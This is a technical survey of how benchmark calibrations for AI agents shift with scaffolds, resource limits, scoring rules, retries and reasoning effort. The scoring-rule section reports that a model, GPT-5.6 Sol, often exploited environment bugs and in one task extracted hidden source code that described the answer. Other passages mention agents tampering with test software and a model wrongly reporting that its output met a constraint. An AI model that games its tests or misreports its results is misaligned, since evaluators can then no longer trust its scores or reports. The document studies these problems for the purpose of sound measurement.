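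Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resources and the kill limit for each task. It advises setting the two far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met these conditions. Anthropic also suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

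### The scoring rule

Evaluators can change a result after the runs are over by scoring them differently. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported such a case in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarizes a model's performance as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and METR detected this more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

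| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

All three rows use the same model and the same runs. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, and there were already few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

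The rule for scoring cheating changes the shape of the IRT success curve on tasks that an agent can exploit. If a model cheats successfully in 30% of its attempts at a task, counting those attempts as failures caps its pass rate at 70%, however able it is. Counting them as successes gives it a pass rate of at least 30%, even if it can't solve the task honestly. Both limits depend on how often the model cheats, which METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the task's wording can also influence. A calibration made with models that rarely cheat may therefore fail for one that often does.

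Stricter scoring doesn't always change results much. *DeepSWE v1.1*, an update to a coding benchmark, began grading only the agent's committed patch in a separate container, which stopped agents from tampering with the test software. Most scores moved by only a few points, and the order at the top stayed the same. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% at one effort setting and rose from 62% to 64% at another. A total score can stay stable, though, even when results on a few tasks change a lot.

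### What to store with each task

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* proposes that every benchmark submission include a "Harness Card" with seven parts:

- **Execution:** the sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits, and how the evaluation starts.
- **Tools:** the tool list, descriptions, selection policy and error messages.
- **Context:** the size limit, ordering, summaries, retrieval and memory.
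- **Scheduling:** the agent's loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation and rollback.
- **Observability:** the logs and checkpoints, and whether others can audit failures.
- **Verification:** output parsing, self-checks, tests and validation of the final patch.
- **Governance:** permissions, handling of secrets and points where a human must approve an action.

The card is meant to disclose configurations without standardizing them. The paper's example lists 50 steps, 120 seconds per step, a 32,000-token context limit and up to three retries after a tool error.

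A calibration needs more than the card's minimum fields, which omit memory and processor limits and the rules for scoring cheating and crashes. Anthropic's results show that these limits can matter. The card also describes a whole submission, but some of these settings vary by task, so a calibration should store the shared settings once and attach each task's own limits and results to its difficulty. Recording the reason for each failure is especially useful because it lets an evaluator apply a new scoring rule without rerunning the tasks.

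Here is an invented record for django-11451, from a calibration of 24 models in one configuration with five attempts each.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task version | SWE-bench Verified, django-11451; checksums of the container and test files |
| Parameters | Rasch difficulty −1.8, standard error 0.26; average ability set to zero |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent; exact version and prompt file |
| Tools and network | Bash only; no network during the run or grading |
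| Context | Full history, no summaries; run ends if the context window is full |
| Stopping and submission | Ends on submission or at a limit; empty patches rejected |
| Inference budget | 250 steps; 2 million tokens; medium reasoning effort; one submission |
| Time limits | 60 seconds per command; 30 minutes per run; 10 minutes for grading |
| Machine | 4 GB of memory guaranteed, killed at 12 GB; 2 processor cores |
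| Scoring rule | Target tests pass and no working test breaks; cheating counts as failure; harness crashes excluded; memory overuse by the agent counts as failure |
| Results of 120 attempts | 96 passes, 18 wrong fixes, 3 timeouts, 1 case of cheating, 2 harness crashes |
| Resources used in passing runs | At most 0.9 GB of memory; longest command 22 seconds |

With this record, an evaluator whose harness stops commands after 30 seconds can expect little change in this task's difficulty, because no passing run needed a longer command. If the limit were 10 seconds, the evaluator would have reason to rerun the task before reusing the difficulty of −1.8.

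## What runs with models and scaffolds crossed show

A record of the old configuration can suggest which tasks a new scaffold will affect, but measuring how much their difficulty changes requires running the same tasks with several models and several scaffolds. The design is *crossed* when every model runs with every scaffold on every task. If each company's model ran only with that company's own scaffold, nobody could tell whether a high score came from the model or the scaffold, however many tasks they ran.

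Comparing average scores can miss a scaffold's effect on individual tasks. In an invented example, a model with scaffold X passes task A 73% of the time and task B 27% of the time, while with scaffold Y it passes each of them 50% of the time. The average is 50% with both scaffolds, which suggests no scaffold effect. But task B is 2 logits harder than task A under X and equally hard under Y, so difficulties calibrated with X would be badly wrong for Y.

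*Generalizability theory*, a branch of test theory from the 1970s, can separate these effects. It treats the effect of each model, scaffold, task and combination of them as a random draw, and estimates the variance of each kind of effect, called a *variance component*. In the example, the component for scaffolds is zero and the component for task-by-scaffold interactions is large. Only interactions that involve the task can undermine a calibration, so the task-by-scaffold component is the relevant one.

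Studies rarely publish how task difficulties change from one scaffold to another. Hardy and colleagues estimate this from 29,923 runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of ten models and seven scaffolds on general work tasks, and *MedicalHarness* did the same with five models and five scaffolds on medical tasks, but both focus on average scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran far more tasks than any other study but also compared averages. *The Double Measurement Confound* has the smallest set of runs, all on τ-bench customer-service tasks.

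| Study | Design | Runs per combination | What the published analysis can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | 54 models, 13 scaffolds, 1,117 tasks; most combinations missing | Usually one | Task-by-scaffold variance |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models × 7 scaffolds × 274 tasks, complete | One | Model-by-scaffold gaps, plus some groups of tasks and single cases |
| *MedicalHarness* | 5 models × 5 scaffolds × 107 tasks, complete | Three | Model-by-scaffold variance within four kinds of task |
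| Shi and colleagues | 8 models, each with 2 of 4 scaffolds, 6,627 tasks | Three | Average effects of models and scaffolds |
| *The Double Measurement Confound* | 3 models × 4 scaffolds × 15 tasks | One | Differences in pass rates |

### How much task difficulties change between scaffolds

To cover all nine benchmarks at once, Hardy and colleagues add terms for the benchmark and its interactions to their equation for the log-odds of success. They treat one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, so their scaffold effects don't include changes in effort. Their main fit is Bayesian and gives these estimates:

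| Source of variation | Standard deviation in logits (95% interval) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 (1.39 to 4.21) | 29.9% |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 (2.25 to 2.58) | 29.7% |
| **Task by scaffold** | **1.03 (0.93 to 1.14)** | **5.5%** |
| Task by model | 0.88 (0.75 to 1.01) | 4.0% |
| Scaffold | 0.79 (0.06 to 1.74) | 4.0% |
| Model | 0.78 (0.52 to 1.07) | 3.2% |
| Benchmark by scaffold | 0.69 (0.06 to 1.43) | 3.1% |
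| Benchmark by model by scaffold | 0.55 (0.24 to 0.79) | 1.6% |
| Benchmark by model | 0.52 (0.12 to 0.80) | 1.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.36 (0.05 to 0.61) | 0.8% |
| Chance and everything else | 1.81 (fixed by the logistic model) | 16.8% |

A share of 5.5% sounds negligible. But much of the total is variation between benchmarks, which doesn't matter to someone who is calibrating one benchmark. The better comparison is with the spread of task difficulties within a benchmark. With standard deviations of 2.41 for tasks and 1.03 for task-by-scaffold effects, the correlation between the difficulties under two scaffolds would be

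$$\frac{2.41^2}{2.41^2 + 1.03^2} \approx 0.85$$

So the old difficulties would still order the tasks fairly well, but they would predict results on individual tasks much less well. Each task has a separate random effect for each scaffold, so the task-specific shift γ between two scaffolds has a standard deviation of 1.03 × √2, or 1.46 logits. About half of all tasks would become at least one logit harder or easier relative to the rest. A shift of one standard deviation changes a 50% chance of passing to 19% or 81%.

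If these shifts are independent from task to task, a longer test averages them out. On 20 tasks of equal weight, they add an error of about 0.33 logits (1.46 divided by √20) to the ordinary standard error of 0.45. The total is 0.56, but the reported standard error would still be 0.45. Shifts with a common cause, such as a missing browser, don't average out. Pooling many scaffolds in the calibration reduces the added error, because the difficulties are already averages. The shift to a new scaffold then has a standard deviation closer to 1.03, and the added error over 20 tasks falls to about 0.23.

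The narrow interval around 1.03 comes from 2,394 combinations of task and scaffold, but these include only 13 scaffolds, 11 of which appear on a single benchmark. The estimate is therefore precise only for the scaffolds that the leaderboard happened to use, and a different pair could be much more alike, or less. Most comparisons are between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark, which is a big change, so a minor update to one scaffold would presumably shift difficulties less.

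The figure holds up fairly well under other methods. Three other regression models put the task-by-scaffold share between 5.2% and 7.0%. When Hardy and colleagues removed one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, it stayed between 2.8% and 6.6%. A method based on distances between results, which doesn't assume that effects follow a bell curve, gave 14.0%. They regard that estimate as an upper bound on interactions, because the method picks up irregular patterns that a sum of effects can't represent.

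### Some benchmarks are much more stable than others

Hardy and colleagues also fitted each benchmark separately. The last column below applies the same correlation formula to their variance shares for tasks and for task-by-scaffold effects.

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Model–scaffold pairs | Task-by-scaffold share | Implied correlation of difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.5% | 0.99 |
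| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17 | 3 | 37 | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 24 | 2 | 26 | 2.6% | 0.91 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 19 | 2 | 25 | 4.6% | 0.90 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 21 | 2 | 34 | 3.6% | 0.89 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 13 | 2 | 14 | 17.2% | 0.72 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 23 | 3 | 42 | 10.1% | 0.71 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 18 | 2 | 30 | 13.7% | 0.71 |
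| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 13 | 2 | 23 | 16.3% | 0.70 |

CORE-Bench Hard is the most encouraging case for reusing a calibration. Its scaffolds differ a lot in overall success, which accounts for an estimated 18% of the variance (very uncertain, with only three scaffolds), but they barely change which tasks are hard. This is close to a uniform shift in difficulty, under which a calibration still holds. Scaffolds change which tasks are hard the most on the two web benchmarks. This makes sense because the scaffold determines how the model views and operates a web page, and a page that is awkward for one browser tool may be easy for another.

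Several rows deserve little weight. SWE-bench Verified Mini, the benchmark most like the Django example, has 24 models and 26 model-scaffold pairs over two scaffolds, so only two models ran with both. Its correlation of 0.91 looks good but rests on almost no direct comparisons. On USACO, only one model ran with both scaffolds. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, which leaves few passes for detecting a change in difficulty.

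### Stable rankings don't imply stable difficulties

Much of the analysis by Hardy and colleagues concerns rankings. They summarize these with a *generalizability coefficient*, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between whatever is being ranked. For models on one benchmark with J tasks and C scaffolds, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{jm}^2/J + \sigma_{mc}^2/C + \sigma_e^2/(JC)}$$

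The σ² terms are the variances of the model effects, the task-by-model effects, the model-by-scaffold effects and the remaining chance variation. A coefficient of 1 means that new tasks and scaffolds would leave the ranking unchanged. For models, the coefficient ranges from 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard. For complete agents, the coefficient is between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark, because a good scaffold then counts as a real advantage.

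Adding tasks does little to improve the ranking of models, because the formula doesn't divide the model-by-scaffold term by the number of tasks, J. With unlimited similar tasks, the largest gain in the coefficient on any benchmark would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline (from 0.572 to 0.669). On Online-Mind2Web, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding scaffolds helps more. With the standard deviations from the first table, the formula for pooled benchmarks gives 0.44 for one benchmark with 50 tasks and one scaffold. Tripling the tasks raises that only to 0.45, while running the original 50 tasks with three scaffolds takes the same number of runs and raises it to 0.57. Hardy and colleagues project 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over all nine benchmarks.

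This formula has no task-by-scaffold term because it assumes that all the models attempt the same tasks with the same scaffolds. An adaptive test gives different models different tasks, so the coefficient doesn't indicate whether a calibration can be reused.

The same goes for *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. It is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.577). Its formula also omits the task-by-scaffold variance. Two scaffolds could rank models identically while disagreeing about which tasks are hard.

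Intervals for such coefficients can be very wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which concerns safety behaviour instead of task success, reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 with an interval from 0 to 0.879. The square root of the coefficient is the correlation between the observed scores and the scores averaged over all the relevant conditions, so that correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.94. A ranking of models by safety could therefore be worthless or nearly settled, and the result can't show whether scaffolds change such rankings.

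### Scaffolds suit some models better than others

Yao and colleagues ran every combination of the ten models, 274 tasks and seven scaffolds, for a total of 19,180 runs. The tasks include updating records and preparing reports. An automatic check of the final files gives partial credit for each completed part, but tampering with protected files or leaking sensitive data reduces the score to zero.

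No scaffold was best for all ten models. For nine of them, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, a small model run locally, it was 39.2 points. Goose, an open-source scaffold, had the highest average score with GPT-5.6 Terra and with GLM-5.3-Flash, and by far the lowest with Qwen.

Such differences reverse rankings. Qwen beat Gemma-4-31B by 5.8 points with the scaffold OpenCode and lost to it by 26.8 with Goose. Kimi-K3 was 8.7 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code and 3.0 ahead with OpenClaw. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a reversal of a few points may be chance, but Qwen's drop with Goose is much too large for that. They attribute Qwen's failures partly to the model choosing tools that didn't work.

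They also chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed the mean score by at most 0.14 points in either direction, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The small differences in mean score are therefore of little use for choosing a scaffold, while the differences in complete solutions seem partly repeatable.

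The pass rule matters here too. GLM-5.3's mean scores under OpenCode and Codex differ by only 1.7 points, but it completed 37 more tasks in full under OpenCode, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. IRT calibrations normally use passes and failures, so comparing partial-credit averages could miss most of the change between scaffolds.

*Harness-Bench* offers subgroup results and examples of changes at the level of tasks. On 71 tasks that require an agent to recover from interrupted or partial work, Gemma scored 16.0 points higher with OpenCode than with Goose, against 3.3 points higher on the other tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 3.8 points lower with OpenCode than with Goose on the same 71 tasks, so one set of corrected difficulties for Goose could not fit both models. In one task, the agent had to collect a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna downloaded both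 with Goose, but with the Hermes scaffold it downloaded only the résumé and then recorded the declaration as missing. One run can't show whether Hermes makes that task harder in general. However, the data contain ten models for every pairing of task and scaffold, so someone could estimate the task-by-scaffold variance from them.

*MedicalHarness* has fewer tasks but runs every combination three times, for 8,025 runs, so interactions can be separated from random variation between runs. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter of the variance in average scores. The models are all open-weight and fairly small, with 26 to 120 billion parameters.

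The 107 tasks fall into four kinds, and the best scaffold depends on the kind. With Gemma4-26B, Codex scored 0.77 on questions about long patient histories and Hermes scored 0.57. On clinical calculations, Codex scored 0.09 and Hermes 0.13. On a shared difficulty scale, switching from Hermes to Codex would make the history questions easier relative to the calculations. The analysis averages over the tasks of each kind, so it doesn't show whether some calculations became harder relative to others.

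The study also found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in how well it scored on questions answered under every scaffold. Some apparent differences in difficulty may therefore be failures to submit, which act more like a ceiling on the success rate than a harder task.

The τ-bench runs in *The Double Measurement Confound* are too few to show whether the scaffold affects pass rates. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15, but chance alone could explain a gap of that size. If four scaffolds were equally good and a model had a 70% chance of passing each task, the best and worst scaffolds would still differ by about 0.24 on average with one attempt at each of 15 tasks. With three models, the largest of their gaps between scaffolds would tend to be bigger.

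### Do scaffolds matter as much as models?

In the pooled estimates from Hardy and colleagues, scaffolds and models vary by almost the same amount, with standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78 logits. The probability that models vary more is about 50%. This only weakly supports the view that scaffolds often matter as much as models, because the interval for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74 logits. Scaffolds could therefore matter less than a tenth as much as models, or more than twice as much.

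Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores varied more with the model than with the scaffold. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model both with a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and with its maker's own scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). They fitted a statistical model to the average scores, with an effect for each AI model, an effect for each scaffold and an allowance for each benchmark's difficulty. The estimated gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

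The choice of models explains much of this disagreement. The eight models deliberately span a wide range of ability, from GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing GPT-5-nano lowers the ratio from 5.2 to 2.7. Across the strongest models from each of the three companies (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), the range is 0.106, only 1.2 times the scaffold range. Among leading models, then, the choice of scaffold matters about as much as the choice of model.

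The *Harness-Bench* scores show the same thing within one experiment. Yao and colleagues publish the mean score of every pairing, and from those 70 numbers one can calculate how the variance divides:

| Models included | Between models | Between scaffolds | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

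Leaving out the two weakest models makes the shares for models and scaffolds nearly equal. The 41% for interaction and chance is hard to interpret because each combination was run only once. If a task's score typically varied by 25 points between identical runs, chance alone would account for about two thirds of that 41%.

The two sides also average over different things. The analysis by Shi and colleagues has no interaction terms, so a scaffold that helps on half of the benchmarks and hurts equally on the other half would have an estimated effect of zero. The differences it leaves unexplained on individual benchmarks have a standard deviation of 0.127, which is more than the range between scaffolds. They include any tendency of a scaffold to suit particular benchmarks, along with models' own strengths and chance.

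Their later results suggest interactions of this kind. They built Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks, from the hardest tasks in the collection and ran nine models on it. Only one of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been in the main experiment. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7% with Claude Code and 15.9% with Terminus-2. Kimi K2.6, a weaker model, did better with Terminus-2 (8.5%) than with Claude Code (6.1%). None of these gaps is large compared with the variation expected by chance. The GPT-5.5 gap is 7 tasks, based on one run with each scaffold, and has a standard error of about 5 tasks if the two runs are treated as independent.

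The reasons for the gaps are more informative for calibration. Terminus-2 gives the model only a command line, without built-in tools for images or the web, so it should be a particular handicap on tasks that need them. In a task-by-task comparison, it also timed out more often, at a rate of 42% compared with 26% for the other scaffolds (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI). Missing tools and timeouts would both change the difficulty of some tasks much more than others, even if the scaffold's average effect were small.

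In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues looked for the single pattern that best explains the differences in scores among 16 pairings of model and scaffold. It accounts for 67.1% of the variance in benchmark averages, but only 32.0% of the variance in results on individual tasks. Chance affects single tasks more than averages, so not all of the gap reflects real strengths and weaknesses. The gap is still a reason not to infer stable task difficulties from stable benchmark scores.

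This experiment could give a much better estimate of the task-by-scaffold variance than any published so far. Three GPT models ran with both Codex and Terminus-2, and three Claude models ran with both Claude Code and Terminus-2. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each of 6,627 tasks three times, and Shi and colleagues have released the full records. An analyst could check whether the same tasks became harder for all three models in a family when the scaffold changed, and use the repeated attempts to estimate how much of the change was due to chance.

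## How token limits, reasoning effort and repeated attempts change difficulty

An evaluator can keep an agent's scaffold and change its inference budget by allowing more attempts at each task, raising the token limit or setting the model to reason for longer. If attempts are independent, the evaluator can use the old calibration to calculate how extra attempts change task difficulty. A token limit mostly lowers success on tasks with long solutions, so its effect can be predicted from records of how many tokens successful runs used. The effect of reasoning effort is much harder to predict, and most of the evidence about it comes from ordinary questions, not agent tasks.

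### Several attempts at each task

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and one pass among k attempts counts as success. All k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In the two-parameter model, $1-p = 1/(1+e^{a(\theta-b)})$. The new difficulty is the ability at which $P_k$ is 50%. Setting $(1-p)^k$ to one half and solving for θ gives

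$$b_k = b + \frac{\ln(2^{1/k}-1)}{a}$$

With ten attempts and a discrimination of 1, the difficulty falls by 2.63 logits, because an agent needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The slope of the success curve at its 50% point is akp/2, where a is the discrimination, k is the number of attempts and p is the chance of success on each attempt. This slope rises from 0.25 with one attempt to 0.33 with ten.

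In the Rasch model every task becomes easier by the same 2.63 logits, so the order and spacing of the difficulties stay the same. But the success curve is no longer a Rasch curve:

| Chance on one attempt | Chance with ten attempts | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.35 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.54 |
| 20% | 89% | 3.50 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6.93 |

An evaluator who subtracts 2.63 from every difficulty and keeps the Rasch formula would predict a 78% success rate for the agent in the third row, which actually succeeds 89% of the time. It's better to keep the old difficulties and replace the Rasch curve with $P_k$.

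If tasks differ in discrimination (a), allowing ten attempts lowers each task's difficulty by 2.63/a logits, so tasks that were equally difficult on one attempt can have very different difficulties on ten. A task with a = 0.5 becomes 5.27 logits easier, and one with a = 2 only 1.32. On one attempt, an agent three logits below both tasks passes the first 18% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time. With ten attempts, it passes them 87% and 2.4% of the time. An evaluator who knows the discriminations can correct for this without new runs, but any error in them carries over to the correction. If the true discrimination is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, the predicted drop in difficulty is 3.29 logits instead of 2.63.

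### When attempts succeed or fail together

A model's separate attempts at a task, each from a fresh start, may well be independent given that model's own chance of passing. But an IRT calibration gives only the average chance for agents of a given ability. Hardy and colleagues estimated task-by-model effects, which show that individual models vary around that average.

Suppose agents of a given ability have, on average, a 20% chance of passing a task in one attempt. If every agent has exactly that chance and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 89%. If instead one agent in five knows a necessary trick and always passes, while the others never do, the average stays at 20% with ten attempts. In an intermediate case, where the chance varies across agents according to a beta distribution and two attempts by the same agent have a correlation of 0.5,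 the average rises to 46%. Attempts also become correlated when they share a faulty container, or when the agent carries a wrong idea from one attempt into the next.

The correlation probably differs between tasks. An agent that lacks a piece of knowledge will fail repeatedly, while an agent that sometimes overlooks a file may succeed on the next try. Allowing ten attempts would then shift difficulty by different amounts for different tasks, even if all tasks had the same discrimination. In the example, the tasks with 89% and 46% success are equally hard with one attempt but 2.3 logits apart with ten.

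Repeated runs avoid this problem. If an agent made n recorded attempts at a task and c of them passed, the chance that k attempts drawn from that record include at least one pass is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This method uses the agent's own results, but it needs at least k recorded attempts per task. An evaluator should apply it to each task and then average the results. If half the tasks have a 10% chance of success per attempt and half have 90%, putting the average of 50% into the formula for $P_k$ predicts 99.9% success with ten attempts, when the true average is 83%.

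### Choosing which attempt to submit

Counting a task as solved if any attempt passes assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. A deployed agent usually has to choose for itself, and if it chooses at random, it is no more likely to succeed with ten attempts than with one.

Suppose instead that the agent has a checker, such as a set of tests it wrote, which accepts a correct solution with probability h and a wrong one with probability f. The agent retries until the checker accepts. With independent attempts and no limit on their number, the odds that the submitted solution is correct are

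$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{h}{f}$$

The log-odds of success rise by ln(h/f), where h is the share of correct solutions the checker accepts and f is the share of wrong ones it accepts. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the gain is 2.20 logits. In the Rasch model this would be a uniform shift if the checker worked equally well on every task, but it probably doesn't. On a task where it still accepts 90% of correct solutions but also accepts 30% of wrong ones, the gain is only 1.10 logits.

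*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed check on `dna-insert`, a Terminal-Bench task. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its output met a numerical constraint, but the benchmark's grader rejected the output for violating it. A checker that missed this kind of error would accept it on every retry.

Agents can also take a vote among their attempts. If wrong attempts tend to give the same answer, voting helps on tasks the agent usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. That makes the success curve steeper without moving its 50% point. The average gain can be small. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Klein and Arora, 2025) compared single reasoned answers from GPT-4.1 Nano with a vote over several. With improved prompts, single answers scored 39.8% on average and voting scored 41.0%, using more than four times as many output tokens.

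### Token limits

Suppose an agent would pass task j with probability $\pi_j$ if it had unlimited tokens. Its successful runs vary in length, and the logarithm of the number of tokens they need follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, so that half of them need fewer than $e^{\mu_j}$ tokens. Under a limit of T tokens, only the runs that finish in time can pass:

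$$P_j(T) = \pi_j\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln T - \mu_j}{s_j}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Here it is the share of successful runs that fit within the limit.

Two invented tasks both have π = 0.6 and s = 1. The median successful run needs 30,000 tokens on the short task and 200,000 on the long one.

| Token limit | Pass rate, short task | Pass rate, long task | Gap in logits |
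|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30% | 1.7% | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 53% | 15% | 1.9 |
| 400,000 | 60% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 2,000,000 | 60% | 59% | 0.03 |
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A calibration made at 2 million tokens would rate these tasks as equally hard, which would be badly wrong at 100,000. It would still hold at 5 million, because 2 million tokens is already enough for both tasks. Changing the limit is therefore harmless if both limits are well above what successful runs need.

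If stronger agents need as many tokens as weaker ones, the Φ term is a ceiling on the success rate, so no agent could pass the long task more than 24% of the time with a limit of 100,000 tokens. In practice, a stronger model may find shorter solutions, which raises its ceiling, or write longer ones, which lowers it. Doubling the tokens a model uses on every task has the same effect as halving its limit.

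An evaluator with logs from runs under a generous token limit can work out the pass rate under a tighter one without new runs or any assumed distribution. For example, the pass rate at 100,000 tokens is the share of all runs that passed within that limit. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the tighter limit, which may be false if it can see its remaining budget and submits early when tokens run low.

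The same logs are much less useful for predicting pass rates under a looser limit. A 15% pass rate at 100,000 tokens could come from the long task above, or from a task that the agent solves quickly 15% of the time and otherwise gets wrong. Raising the limit to 400,000 tokens would increase the long task's pass rate to 45% but leave the other task's at 15%. The share of runs that hit the old limit helps distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't show how many of those runs would have succeeded with more tokens.

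### Harder problems use more tokens

On the 820 single-turn problems in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), nearly every model's average token use per problem grew roughly exponentially with the problem's difficulty. The paper estimated one difficulty and one discrimination per problem from 53 test configurations, 52 of which pair a model with a level of reasoning effort. At least on ordinary questions like these, a token limit would therefore distort a calibration more than if long solutions were spread evenly over easy and hard tasks.

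These averages include failed answers, so they don't directly measure how many tokens a success needs. But if the pattern holds for successful runs by agents, a token limit lowers pass rates most on hard tasks. Suppose the median need is 50,000 tokens at difficulty 0 and doubles with every logit, with s = 1 and a limit of 200,000. Without the limit, an agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty would pass half the time. Under the limit, such an agent would pass 46% of the time at difficulty 0, 25% at difficulty 2 and 4% at difficulty 4, so the tasks would appear 0.2, 1.1 and 3.1 logits harder. An adaptive test gives strong agents hard tasks, so their estimated abilities would fall most, and the gap between strong and weak agents would shrink.

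Results can also depend on how runs that end early are scored. Patel and colleagues treat empty responses as missing data, and their share ranged from 0% to about 13% across configurations. Several configurations with high reasoning effort were at the top of that range, because longer reasoning hits more timeouts and length limits. GPT-5.4's raw average was slightly lower at extra-high effort (0.616) than at high effort (0.620), but its estimated ability was slightly higher (1.23 versus 1.21).

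It is reasonable to treat a run that ended in a server error as missing data, but harder to defend doing the same for a run that exceeded its token limit, because the agent failed under the conditions of the test. Excluding such runs can also inflate the ability estimate if, on the same problem, the model tends to use more tokens when its approach is wrong than when it is right.

### What an effort setting does

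Many models have a reasoning-effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high, but it doesn't work the same way in all of them. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six kinds of reasoning problem. On arithmetic, both models used almost the same number of tokens at every effort level. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts mainly as an upper limit on reasoning, and that training determines how the models spread tokens over problems.

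Sun and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort in newer models comes closer to multiplying cost by a fixed factor. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, where extra reasoning gained nothing, extra-high effort still cost 2.5 times as much as low effort on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times as much on SWE-bench Pro.

If the effort setting is an upper limit on reasoning, raising it should mainly help on long problems, as in the token-limit model. If it multiplies the reasoning on every task, raising it could change results on problems of any length. So "high effort" in a calibration record doesn't mean much without the model's name and the number of tokens it used.

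### Effort on single-answer questions

Patel and colleagues give each pairing of model and effort level its own ability but keep one set of difficulties for all of them. Going from low to high effort raised ability by 0.92 logits for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.62 for GPT-5.4, as much as the difference between some leading models. The gains level off, and GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from high to extra-high. (These logits come from partial-credit scores, so they aren't exactly comparable with log-odds of passing an agent task.)

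Raising reasoning effort from low to high helped more on some kinds of problem than on others. The average gain across models was 0.81 logits on problems labelled as temporal reasoning and 0.80 on "intuitive" ones, but only 0.33 on geography and 0.34 on biology. Temporal reasoning therefore became about half a logit easier relative to geography. This task-specific shift is moderate, but averages over labels can hide larger changes in single problems, and a problem can have several labels.

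The calibration looks stable when any one configuration is removed. Patel and colleagues removed each in turn, re-estimated the difficulties from the rest, and recovered the removed configuration's ability to within 0.063 logits. This is a weak test of whether the difficulties hold across effort levels, because the remaining data usually include the same model at other levels. A stronger test would estimate the difficulties from low-effort runs only and use them to predict high-effort results on each problem.

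Potamitis and colleagues compared effort levels on individual problems. They ran GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash ten times at each of three levels, and classed each problem as better, worse or unchanged according to whether the confidence intervals overlapped. Higher effort steadily increased output tokens but produced no statistically reliable gain in average scores.

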